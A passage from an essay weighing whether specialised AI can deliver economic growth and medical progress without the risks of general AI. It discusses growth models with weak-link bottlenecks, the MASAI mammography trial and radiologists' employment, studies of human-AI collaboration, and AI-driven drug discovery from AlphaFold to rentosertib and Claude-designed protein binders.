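Ordinary gains from partial automation are not bundled in this way. A robotaxi, a warehouse robot and a program that processes invoices can each lower costs in part of the economy without being able to do much else. Past automation was similarly narrow, and by Jones and Tonetti's accounting it produced most of the productivity growth since 1950.

An intermediate case, in which AI could do all cognitive work but robots lagged behind, would be a bad bargain. Such AI would be general AI by any definition, so society would take on most of the associated dangers before growth became explosive. Output would rise by only 19% to 48% in the examples above, plus whatever the AI added through research.

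It also matters how much people would lose by keeping some tasks for themselves. Suppose that machines do 97% of all tasks at no cost and people do the other 3% forever. Workers would concentrate on about a sixth of their present tasks, and the model's equations imply that income per person would end up around 18 times its current level, even if people never got better at their work. If the reserved 3% consisted of the human decisions that Growiec and Prettner regard as the limit on growth, society would give up endless acceleration but could still get that 18-fold increase. However, a country or company that handed over the last 3% would eventually outgrow the others, so competition would make it difficult to keep those tasks for people. In Jones's extinction model, extra growth alone justifies little risk at typical values of risk aversion.

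### Harm needs only one broken link

In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, Balsinde (2026) puts the delay before explosive growth at 75 years and suggests that this may give humanity time to deal with AI's existential risks.

That conclusion holds only if the danger arrives as slowly as the growth. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links delay growth but may bring harm sooner. Large gains require machines to take over the vast majority of tasks, but damage to a single essential task can be very harmful. His example is an AI with superhuman skill at software engineering, which a malicious user could direct at the financial system or a virology lab.

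We can use the same production function that shows little gain from unlimited software to estimate the effect of losing software. With σ at 0.3, unlimited software adds 0.9% to output, while losing half of all software would cut output by about 3% and losing nine tenths would cut it by about half. With σ at 0.5, losing nine tenths would cut output by 15%, still several times the 2% gain from unlimited software. These figures are rough. They ignore the backups and workarounds firms would use, which would reduce the losses, but also the greater difficulty of substitution in the first days after a failure, which would increase them.

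The attack on the virology lab could kill millions if a pathogen escaped, whereas a fall in output alone would not be a catastrophe on that scale. The attack would require AI that is excellent at only one kind of work, which could exist long before AI that can do most jobs. So automation well short of general AI can still be dangerous when the automated task gives access to something essential. The software skill could cause its worst harm years before the growth explosion that is supposed to compensate for the risk.

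### The case that growth will come sooner

Much of the criticism of Jones and Tonetti concerns speed. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, responds to their January draft, in which output was only 4% higher by 2040. He finds the model reasonable as an account of the past but thinks it contains little that is specific to AI. He makes several objections:

- New ideas in the model improve all kinds of work at once, whereas companies would have strong incentives to aim research at whichever task was holding them back.
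- The model doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves itself.
- It estimates its parameters from past decades, although the last three to five years may have changed them. AI might make it easier to search and combine earlier research, for instance.
- It has no "digital workers", whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce.
- People and machines never work together on a task, although many people use AI in just that way.

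The March draft partly addresses the objection about past data, since its second scenario applies the computer industry's pace to the whole economy. The digital workers would change less than they seem to, because a program that does a person's task already counts as a machine in the model. More such programs would make those tasks cheaper but wouldn't help with the tasks that no program can do.

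The objections about aiming research at bottlenecks and about people working with machines are more important, because they concern whether fast growth requires replacing people. If people always have to do some tasks, long-run growth equals the rate at which people get better at them. Jones and Tonetti assume this rate is 0.5% a year. If AI assistance raised it to 3%, long-run growth would also be 3%, even if machines never took over those tasks. That is well short of explosive growth, but it is one and a half times the growth rate of the past 150 years.

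Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. He predicts that around the end of this decade, robots will be able to do general labour as well as a typical person, and AI will outperform people at any of Jones and Tonetti's examples that matter for growth. He points out that their data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effect of AI systems that apply what they learn on one task to others. He also cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, showing that the length of tasks AI can complete is increasing rapidly.

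He attributes the slow growth in the model almost entirely to the low σ, but the rate of automation seems to matter more for his own forecast. At the historical rate of 1.7%, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases growth only from about 2.9% to 3.9%. Reaching 30% with σ at 0.3 requires machines to take over human tasks twelve times as fast as they have in the past. His forecast therefore depends on the robots. METR's tasks are mostly software work, so progress on them is weak evidence about physical work such as rewiring a house. Jones notes in his slides that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the American military research agency DARPA held its 2005 race for them. Bayesian Investor himself expects other weak links, such as energy, to limit growth once human labour no longer does.

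Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then both at the research group Epoch AI, reach a similar view of AI's potential with a different argument. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they argue that research accounts for only a modest share of past productivity growth. They add that a researcher's job requires so many different skills that an AI able to do all of it could do most other jobs too. Epoch's GATE model (2025) shows how broad automation could accelerate. Investment in computing lets AI take over more tasks, which raises output, and the added output funds more computing. Jones and Tonetti place GATE among the models in which automating both production and research can lead to explosive growth.

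Erdil and Barnett therefore disagree with Jones and Tonetti mostly about timing. Both pairs expect the largest gains to come from AI that can do most of what people do, so neither gives much reason to hope that specialised systems could produce a growth explosion. If Erdil and Barnett are right about the timing, society would have to decide within years rather than decades whether to accept the catastrophic risks of such AI in order to get its growth benefits.

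### Could automated AI research be a shortcut?

AI research involves a small part of the economy's tasks: writing code, designing experiments, running them and interpreting the results. If AI could do those, it might quickly produce better AI that could automate the remaining tasks. Growth would still depend on broad automation, but people would only have to automate one field themselves.

Research has weak links too. Even if software engineering cost an AI laboratory nothing, the laboratory would still have to wait for computers to finish its experiments. Jones and Tonetti cite work by Benjamin Jones (2025), which suggests that bottlenecks may limit AI's effect on growth even when it automates research and development. If Jones and Tonetti's formula is applied to research, making research ten times as productive would require automating 90% of it, measured by cost, if σ is 0.5, and 99.5%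 if σ is 0.3.

The faster growth from a single boost to research productivity would also fade. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the stock of ideas initially grows by 1% a year. If research became ten times as productive overnight, and spending on it kept growing by 3% a year, idea growth would jump to 10%. It would then fall to about 5.6% after three years and 3% after ten, as researchers used up the easier ideas.

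An explosion therefore requires the loop to be strong enough. With the model's parameters, 1% more ideas would have to increase effective research by more than 3%. That threshold describes research across the whole economy, and the figure for AI research could be much lower or higher. Ideas about AI might spread at once to millions of running copies, which would strengthen the loop, but a shortage of chips would weaken it. As Coey says, Jones and Tonetti's model cannot settle the question because it has a single stock of ideas.

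Even a successful shortcut would not separate the growth from the danger. The first system in the loop might specialize in AI research, but the growth would come from its successors, which would have to be able to do nearly everything. This is the strongest form of spillover, because the narrow system would be built to produce the general one. A society that wanted faster research without that result could direct automated researchers to batteries, crops or medicines instead of AI, but it would have to accept the more modest gains that come from improving some steps and leaving the rest to people.

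## Cancer screening: machines that assist and machines that replace

A program that reads mammograms is one of the narrowest kinds of AI. It takes no actions, and nobody could use its one skill to plan an attack or seize power. Its errors could hurt many patients, but it poses no catastrophic risk. The open questions are how much good such programs do, and whether they do it by assisting radiologists or by replacing them.

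### The MASAI trial

The best evidence comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026).

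In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The table combines the final results with earlier ones that Sánchez (2026) compiled in *Augmentation or erosion?*. *Interval cancers* are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before a woman's next screening, or within two years of her last one.

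| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | |

The researchers set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its goal but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the drop from 93 cases to 82 as a benefit, but chance could easily explain a difference of 11.

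AI-supported screening found about 75 more cancers than double reading, far more than the fall in interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably would not have been found within two years otherwise. Some would have been found later, when they were harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those leads to needless treatment. As Sánchez points out, the trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

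The program assisted the first reader by marking suspicious areas and replaced the second reader for most women. A 44% cut in workload implies that nearly nine in ten mammograms went to a single radiologist. A British trial with 700,000 women is now testing whether software can replace the second reader (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*).

Better screening for one disease is a small part of the medical progress assumed in Jones's extinction model, where AI halves the death rate. Breast cancer kills about 0.7 million women a year, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. That is roughly 1% of the 62 million deaths a year implied by Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day. Specialised AI would need to improve both detection and treatment for many diseases to come close to halving the death rate.

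### Why radiologists still have jobs

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* reports that Hinton has since said he meant only image analysis, and that he now expects radiologists to work with AI.

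Most counts show that the profession has grown. The number of American radiologists enrolled to treat patients under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to Imaging Technology News (2024). The profession grew only slightly faster than the population. Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* gives 11.1 radiologists per 100,000 Americans in 2010 and 11.5 in 2022.

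The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) estimates that there were 26,770 radiologists in May 2025, down from its estimate of 31,960 for May 2023. However, its survey leaves out self-employed people, including many doctors who own their practices, so these figures are weak evidence of a decline.

A survey by the medical website Medscape found that radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Only about 177 radiologists took part, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*. A larger survey by Doximity, a network for doctors, found a 6.6% rise, according to AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025*.

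Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, gives several reasons why Hinton's forecast failed. Most programs look for a single finding in a single type of image, and their accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital that didn't supply the training data. Reading images also took up only 36% of radiologists' time in a 2012 study of three hospitals. The rest went to tasks such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If a machine did all the reading, a radiologist could handle at most about 1.6 times as many patients (1/0.64), because the remaining tasks are weak links that would still take as much time per patient.

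Faster reading can also increase demand for scans. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 98% more productive at reading CT scans within a year. In the United States, quicker results led to more imaging, which rose by 60% per insured patient between 2000 and 2008.

Rules also protect radiologists. Medicare and Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, and Mousa quotes malpractice policies that exclude diagnoses made by software alone. These rules would keep radiologists employed even if a machine did better without them, so the profession's survival is weaker evidence for augmentation than it first appears. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) reports that the head of New York City's public hospital system said the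 system could replace "a great deal of radiologists with AI" if regulators allowed it.

### The economic case for assistance

Several economists argue that AI would do more good by augmenting people than by imitating them. In *The Turing Trap*, Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) imagines that an inventor in ancient Greece had built machines to do every job of the time. The Greeks could have stopped working, but they would still have had no vaccines or electricity. He argues that most of the rise in living standards since then came from doing things nobody could do before.

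Brynjolfsson also argues that workers whose skills a machine complements have the bargaining power to insist on a share of what it produces, whereas workers it replaces depend on its owners. He thinks that engineers, companies and governments nevertheless favour replacement too much. American tax law encourages it, for example, by taxing wages more heavily than income from capital.

*Automation and New Tasks*, by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2019), explains why two centuries of automation did not leave people without work. Machines displaced workers from old tasks, but technology also created new tasks in which people had the advantage. Radiology is an example, since nobody read X-rays before their discovery in 1895. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, by Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson (2026), applies this idea to AI. It argues that technology that creates new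 tasks helps workers most reliably, that markets will supply too little of it, and that governments should therefore encourage it.

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), one of the largest workplace studies, shows how assistance can help workers. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company, which gave them access at different times to an assistant built on a language model. During live chats, the assistant suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore. Comparing agents who had the assistant with those who didn't have it yet showed that it raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. The least experienced and least skilled agents improved by about 30%, while the best gained little speed and lost a little quality. The assistant was trained on the best agents' conversations, so its suggestions passed their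 methods on to novices.

Gains of this size in some jobs may add little to the productivity of the whole economy. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, that it would be profitable to use for 23% of those within ten years, and that it would cut their costs by about 14%. Multiplying the three gives a gain in total factor productivity of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year. He based the cost estimate partly on early results from the customer-support study.

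Later estimates are mostly higher:

- Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) used Acemoglu's own method with different readings of the evidence and arrived at about 0.7 percentage points a year.
- Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, put the figure at 0.25 to 0.6 points a year in *Miracle or Myth?* (2024).
- The AI company Anthropic (2025) estimated 1.8 points a year for labour productivity, which is a broader measure, from how long tasks in its users' conversations would have taken without AI. It later cut this to about one point to allow for tasks at which the AI fails.

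Anthropic has an interest in a high figure, and its method relies on its own model's estimates of how long tasks take. Still, even one extra percentage point a year would raise American growth by half, which would be a large benefit. None of these growth estimates separates the gains from assisting people from the gains from replacing them, so we can't tell how much would remain if people stayed involved in every task.

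Whether a machine assists or replaces people may also depend on whose work one looks at. In *The Turing Transformation* (2023), Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue that automating one person's task can augment someone else. Satellite navigation, for instance, automated the knowledge of streets that London taxi drivers spent years acquiring, which let many people without it drive for a living. Sánchez describes a trial with 900 diabetic patients in which a program that looks for eye disease correctly identified 87% of those who had it and 91% of those who didn't, with no specialist checking its results at the clinic. The program similarly automates an eye specialist's task but lets a clinic without a specialist offer the test. A policy that discouraged automation would also have to discourage such programs.

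### When the human makes the result worse

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The argument for augmentation depends on the combination doing better than either. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse at making decisions, such as spotting fake reviews, than at creating things, such as text.

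Radiologists sometimes trust AI advice too much and sometimes too little. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists graded 82% correctly when the suggestion was right but 46% when it was wrong, and inexperienced ones fell from 80% to 20%. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found the opposite error with chest X-rays. Their AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists in the experiment, but seeing its predictions didn't improve the radiologists' average accuracy, largely because they gave the predictions too little weight. The researchers concluded that hospitals should usually assign a case to either the radiologist or the AI rather than to both.

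Laboratory results can also mislead. American clinics adopted an earlier generation of mammogram software after it did well in trials, and by 2010 they were using it for 74% of the country's mammograms. Mousa describes a study of 43 clinics in which those that adopted the software performed 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. MASAI's results deserve more trust because the trial tested the program in a working screening service. Its design may also have improved the results, since the program determined how many radiologists should read each mammogram as well as advising them. In most of the experiments that Vaccaro and her colleagues pooled, the person and the AI instead worked on the same decision.

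People may find it harder to add anything useful when the AI is more general. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which some doctors had access to the language model GPT-4 while working through written cases. Those with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors therefore did not clearly benefit from a system that outperformed them on this test, though written cases leave out much of a doctor's work, such as examining the patient and deciding what to ask.

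People may also lose the skills they need to check the machine. In one colonoscopy study, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before AI was introduced. After they began using it routinely, they found growths in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it. The study had no randomised comparison, so other changes may have contributed to the decline.

If these patterns persist, better AI will strengthen the incentive to remove the human. As long as radiologists catch errors that the program misses, a hospital has a medical reason to have them read scans. Once they introduce more errors than they catch, the hospital would be paying for worse results, and patients would have reason to object. A law could still require a doctor's signature, but the drawbacks of that law would grow as the machine improved.

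### Supervision, and the risks it leaves

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay involved by moving to different work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they forecast that a growing share of jobs will consist of specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them, much as factory workers came to tend machines after industrialisation. They think companies will want human supervision even without regulation, because unsupervised AI would make too many costly mistakes.

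Restrepo (2025) gives reasons for doubt in *We Won't Be Missed*, which models an economy where computers can eventually do every kind of work, which would include supervision. People may keep some jobs, but nobody earns more than the cost of the computing that could do the same work, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that such AI is a long way off, and radiology's first decade with AI supports that view. The dispute is about how long people will remain useful as supervisors. Restrepo's model doesn't give a date, but the experiments suggest that for some medical decisions it could be years rather than generations.

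Augmentation lowers the catastrophic risks of handing over control for as long as it lasts, because the AI system only advises and its owners still depend on their employees. A person may also stop an error before it spreads, although the mammogram experiments show that this check can be unreliable. Competitive pressure to let AI act without approval weakens these protections.

However, a mammogram reader is free of catastrophic risk because it can do only one narrow task, not because a radiologist works with it. A version that worked entirely alone would be no more able to cause a catastrophe. The customer-support assistant, by contrast, ran on a general language model. The company used it only for customer support, but people can use such a model for advice on many other subjects.

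Augmentation does not by itself lower the risk of misuse, because the danger comes from the person using the AI. The assistant gave new support agents some of the skill of experts, and a sufficiently capable one could give similar help to a novice who wanted to make a pathogen.

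## Drug discovery: how far specialised AI goes without general AI

Specialised AI helps doctors detect disease and helps chemists find and design drugs to treat it. People disagree about whether it could deliver most of the possible medical progress, or whether that would take an AI able to do a biologist's whole job.

### From target to patient

Drug development usually starts with a *target*, typically a protein that plays a part in a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that blocks or alters the target, then test the best candidates in cells and animals before anyone gives one to a person. The whole process can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*

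The table gives typical figures for the main stages. The discovery time comes from *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a review of AI in drug development. The trial figures come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

| Stage | Typical time | Share that moves on | What AI has changed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a molecule | 3–5 years | – | About 18 months in the best-known case |
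| Phase 1: safety and dose, in 20–100 people | Several months | 70% | A higher success rate |
| Phase 2: first signs that it works, in up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | 33% | No proven advantage |
| Phase 3: comparison with the alternative, in 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years | 25–30% | No proven advantage |

Multiplying the three shares shows that only six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter human trials get through Phase 3. The FDA then decides whether to approve them.

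Bilodeau notes that AI-discovered drugs have tended to do better than others in Phase 1, but that the advantage might not last. Phase 1 mostly shows whether people can tolerate the molecule. Phase 2, where two thirds of drugs fail, also depends on whether the target matters in the disease, and designing molecules faster helps little if the target is wrong.

### AlphaFold's success, and why it is hard to repeat

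Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. That shape largely determines what the protein does and where a drug could attach to it, and measuring it in a laboratory can take months or years. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have published free predictions for more than 200 million proteins. DeepMind says over three million researchers have used AlphaFold, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

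AlphaFold is the best evidence that a narrow system can solve an important scientific problem. (Models that design new molecules bring a risk of misuse, even when they are just as narrow.)

AlphaFold's success may be hard to repeat elsewhere in medicine. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* attributes its strength to a specialised dataset that scientists collected over decades. The task was also well defined, and researchers could check each prediction against a measured structure. There is no similar dataset on what happens when doctors block each protein in sick people, because only trials can supply that information.

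AlphaFold's effect on patients is still indirect. Isomorphic Labs, which DeepMind's parent company set up to turn this kind of AI into medicines, has raised at least $7.7 billion but has not tested a drug in people or announced which drugs it is developing, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight*.

### Rentosertib and the clinical record

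Rentosertib has gone further. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and to generate a molecule that blocks it. Getting from a target to a candidate for further testing usually takes three to five years. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, which describes this work, reports that it took roughly 18 months. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* advises caution about such figures because they come from the industry itself.

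After a Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers, Insilico tested the drug in 71 patients in China in a Phase 2a trial, published in Nature Medicine in 2025. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the researchers randomly assigned patients to 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, 60 mg once a day or a placebo. Treatment lasted up to 12 weeks, and patients kept taking their usual medicines.

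The trial mainly tested safety, but it also measured *forced vital capacity*, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that patients on 60 mg once a day gained 98.4 mL on average, while those on the placebo lost 20.3 mL. The difference of about 119 mL is promising, because *TechBio 3.0* puts the smallest change that matters to patients at about 80 mL. However, each group had only about 18 people, and picking the best of three doses tends to overstate the drug's effect.

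A Phase 3 trial of rentosertib began in September 2026. It will follow 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for a year each to see whether the drug slows their loss of lung capacity (Excélsior, *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*). The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of the trial if all goes well (Insilico Medicine, 2026). AI could have saved at most about the same amount of time during discovery.

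As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. In two Phase 3 trials, about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on a placebo. Takeda expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027. The company also says the pill beat deucravacitinib, an approved drug of the same type, in a direct comparison (RTTNews, *Takeda's Zasocitinib Shows Superior Skin Clearance In Phase 3 Psoriasis Trial*, 2026).

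How much credit AI deserves for zasocitinib is debatable. Its discoverer, Nimbus Therapeutics, combined machine learning with physics simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds against a known target. AIAIAI.FYI reports that Nimbus's head of research rejects the description "first AI-approved drug". He dates the compound to 2020, so it will have taken about seven years to reach the FDA's decision.

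Some drug candidates identified with AI have failed, including one from Verge Genomics for the nerve disease ALS, which never got past an early trial.

### The case for a "virtual biologist"

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei argues that tools like these will miss most of what AI could do for medicine. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells general AI, but he used to be a biologist. He thinks people should picture AI as a "virtual biologist" rather than a way to analyse data. It would do everything biologists do, including inventing new methods and running experiments through laboratory robots or human assistants. Millions of copies would work at 10 to 100 times human speed, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.

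He argues that a few discoveries drive most of the progress in biology, such as CRISPR, which lets scientists edit genes, and the mRNA technology behind some COVID-19 vaccines. He estimates that such discoveries happen about once a year and account for more than half of all progress in biology, and that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often. Biology would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He suggests that this could eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan to 150 years, which is close to the medical gain in Jones's extinction model.

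He gives several reasons to think that more intelligence would produce more discoveries. The same few people often make the discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come sooner. Scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Successful projects were also often small and unfashionable, which suggests that ingenuity mattered more than money.

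This evidence is weaker than it looks. The value of CRISPR is obvious in hindsight, but nobody counts the odd features of bacteria that turned out not to be useful. Amodei also says that a lack of support from other scientists often delayed promising work, and greater intelligence would not necessarily fix that.

He lists five limits on what intelligence can do:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones.
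- **Missing data.** Cleverness can't always make up for measurements that nobody has taken.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are too chaotic for even a very powerful AI to predict much better than people can.
- **Human constraints.** These include laws on clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects AI to get around many of these limits over time, for instance by developing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments. But the limits are why he predicts a tenfold acceleration rather than a hundredfold one, and why he is very sceptical that a century of progress could happen in one year.

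If he is right, the largest medical gains come with the risk of losing control of AI. His virtual biologist can order materials, direct people and work alone for weeks on almost any subject, so it combines the autonomy, generality and intelligence that Aguirre considers so dangerous together.

### What general models have done so far

General models have begun to do parts of a biologist's job. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), two versions of the general model Claude designed *binders*, small proteins that attach to a target protein, as many medicines do. The researchers gave Claude detailed instructions and a large amount of computing power, then left it to work almost alone for a day or two. Two outside companies made and tested the designs. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) worked, compared with 10% to 15% in typical projects. Claude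 succeeded on 14 of the 15 targets.

In this experiment, Claude ran specialised models that others had built. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* lists RFdiffusion and ProteinMPNN among them. Claude replaced the expert who normally spends days, and often weeks, operating these models, but not the models themselves. A society that used only the specialised models would lose those weeks, a small delay in a process that takes more than a decade.

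The experiment also can't show whether Claude is better than an expert, because no expert worked on the same targets with the same tools, instructions and computing power. On one target, 40% of the designs from Claude's stronger version worked, compared with 3.7% of the entries in a public competition, but the competitors may have had far less computing power. Greater general ability didn't reliably lead to better results either. The stronger version failed on TNFα, the protein that the arthritis drug Humira blocks, while the weaker version succeeded.

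Laura Luebbert and her colleagues ran a more direct test of what specialised tools add. They asked several AI agents, including Claude and GPT, to retrieve the genetic sequences of viruses from a public database. Even the best agents made too many errors to build a reliable dataset. When the researchers gave them a tool written for that database, accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

Anthropic's supporters could answer that these tasks are the wrong ones to judge by. Jonah Cool, who works on the company's science partnerships, told Fortune (2026) that AlphaFold's achievement was "incredible" but that Anthropic is aiming for AI that works with scientists throughout the research process. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the best-known attempt at this.

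About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching genetic data for *reverse transcriptases*, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and gathered more than 200,000 candidates. One agent found a repeating DNA pattern like the one in CRISPR next to the gene for one of these enzymes, in viruses that infect bacteria. Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, so only the pattern and a neighbouring protein of unknown function were new.

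Anthropic's human scientists then confirmed in the laboratory that bacteria carrying the pattern make small RNA molecules from it, but they have not shown what the system does or even that the enzyme is active, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished research contains "essentially the same finding". He says his team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Scripps News reports that he shared drafts of his dissertation and analyses through a private account. Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the research. He thinks it more likely that the search involved more existing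 knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

Even if Claude found the pattern independently, this shows a very fast search rather than a new treatment. Amodei says it took 25 years to get from a similar observation to gene editing. He would expect AI to shorten that interval too, but someone would still have to do the experiments. Scripps News quotes Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, as saying that robots are not close to handling the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost instinctively.

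General models have advanced faster in mathematics, where checking a result doesn't require waiting for cells to grow. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. The manuscripts may be good evidence that the model can reason, but they don't show how much reasoning alone can speed up medicine.

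### If discovery took no time at all

Suppose a new drug takes twelve years, four of them spent on discovery. If AI made discovery instantaneous, the other eight years would remain. The whole process would be 1.5 times as fast, far short of the tenfold acceleration that Amodei predicts, which would cut it to about 14 months.

The success rate matters as well as the speed. The next table uses the FDA's figures for how many drugs pass each phase.

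| What AI changes | Years to approval | Drugs that get through Phase 3, per 100 that enter trials |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 6–7 |
| Discovery takes no time | 8 | 6–7 |
| Discovery takes no time, and twice as many drugs pass Phase 2 | 8 | 12–14 |
| Discovery takes no time, and everything after it takes half as long | 4 | 6–7 |

If discovery were instant, each new drug would arrive four years earlier. After that, the number of drugs arriving each year would be unchanged unless companies put more candidates into trials. Specialised AI might be able to choose better targets, which would raise that number without more trials. Rentosertib is an early test of this because AI chose its target.

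Amodei thinks the eight remaining years could be shortened. He argues that trials are slow mostly because most drugs barely work, and that a drug that worked very well could go through the whole process in about a year. Statistics partly support this, because the number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of the effect's size. A drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many patients.

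Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial shows how much time smaller trials could save. It needs 320 patients and should report its main results in October 2029, 37 months after it began. Each patient takes the drug for 12 months. If recruitment accounts for the other 25 months, a trial with 80 patients could finish in about 18 months. To finish sooner, doctors would need an earlier sign of benefit. If they could judge the drug after 12 weeks of treatment, the 80-patient trial would take about nine months.

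Recruiting patients for a trial can take about two years. Generate Biomedicines is testing an AI-optimised antibody for severe asthma in two Phase 3 trials of 786 people each. It treated the first patient in January 2026 and doesn't expect to finish recruiting until the first half of 2028.

Shorter trials have drawbacks, however. If none of 80 people taking a drug has a particular side effect, that side effect could still occur in nearly 4% of patients. With 320 people, that upper limit falls to about 1%. An early sign of benefit is useful only if it predicts what happens to patients later, and establishing that takes long studies.

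This problem is worst for drugs against ageing, which would matter most for doubling the lifespan. Insilico Medicine reports that rentosertib lowered patients' "biological age" on six different measures, but nobody knows whether that means the patients will live longer. Amodei says reliable measures of ageing may be the most important thing missing.

His example of a fast approval is the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which took nine months. Those vaccines worked very well, but their trials still enrolled tens of thousands of people. The trials finished quickly partly because so many people were catching the virus. Trials of a drug for a rare, slow disease wouldn't have that advantage.

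General AI would therefore matter most if it could find drugs with much larger effects, or develop laboratory tests that reliably predict what will happen in people. Other improvements don't require AI, so society could have them without accepting any risk from it. Governments could cut paperwork, pay for more trial centres or review applications faster. Anthropic acknowledges that many parts of speeding up drug development depend more on policy and operations than on scientific ability.

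### What specialised AI has and hasn't shown

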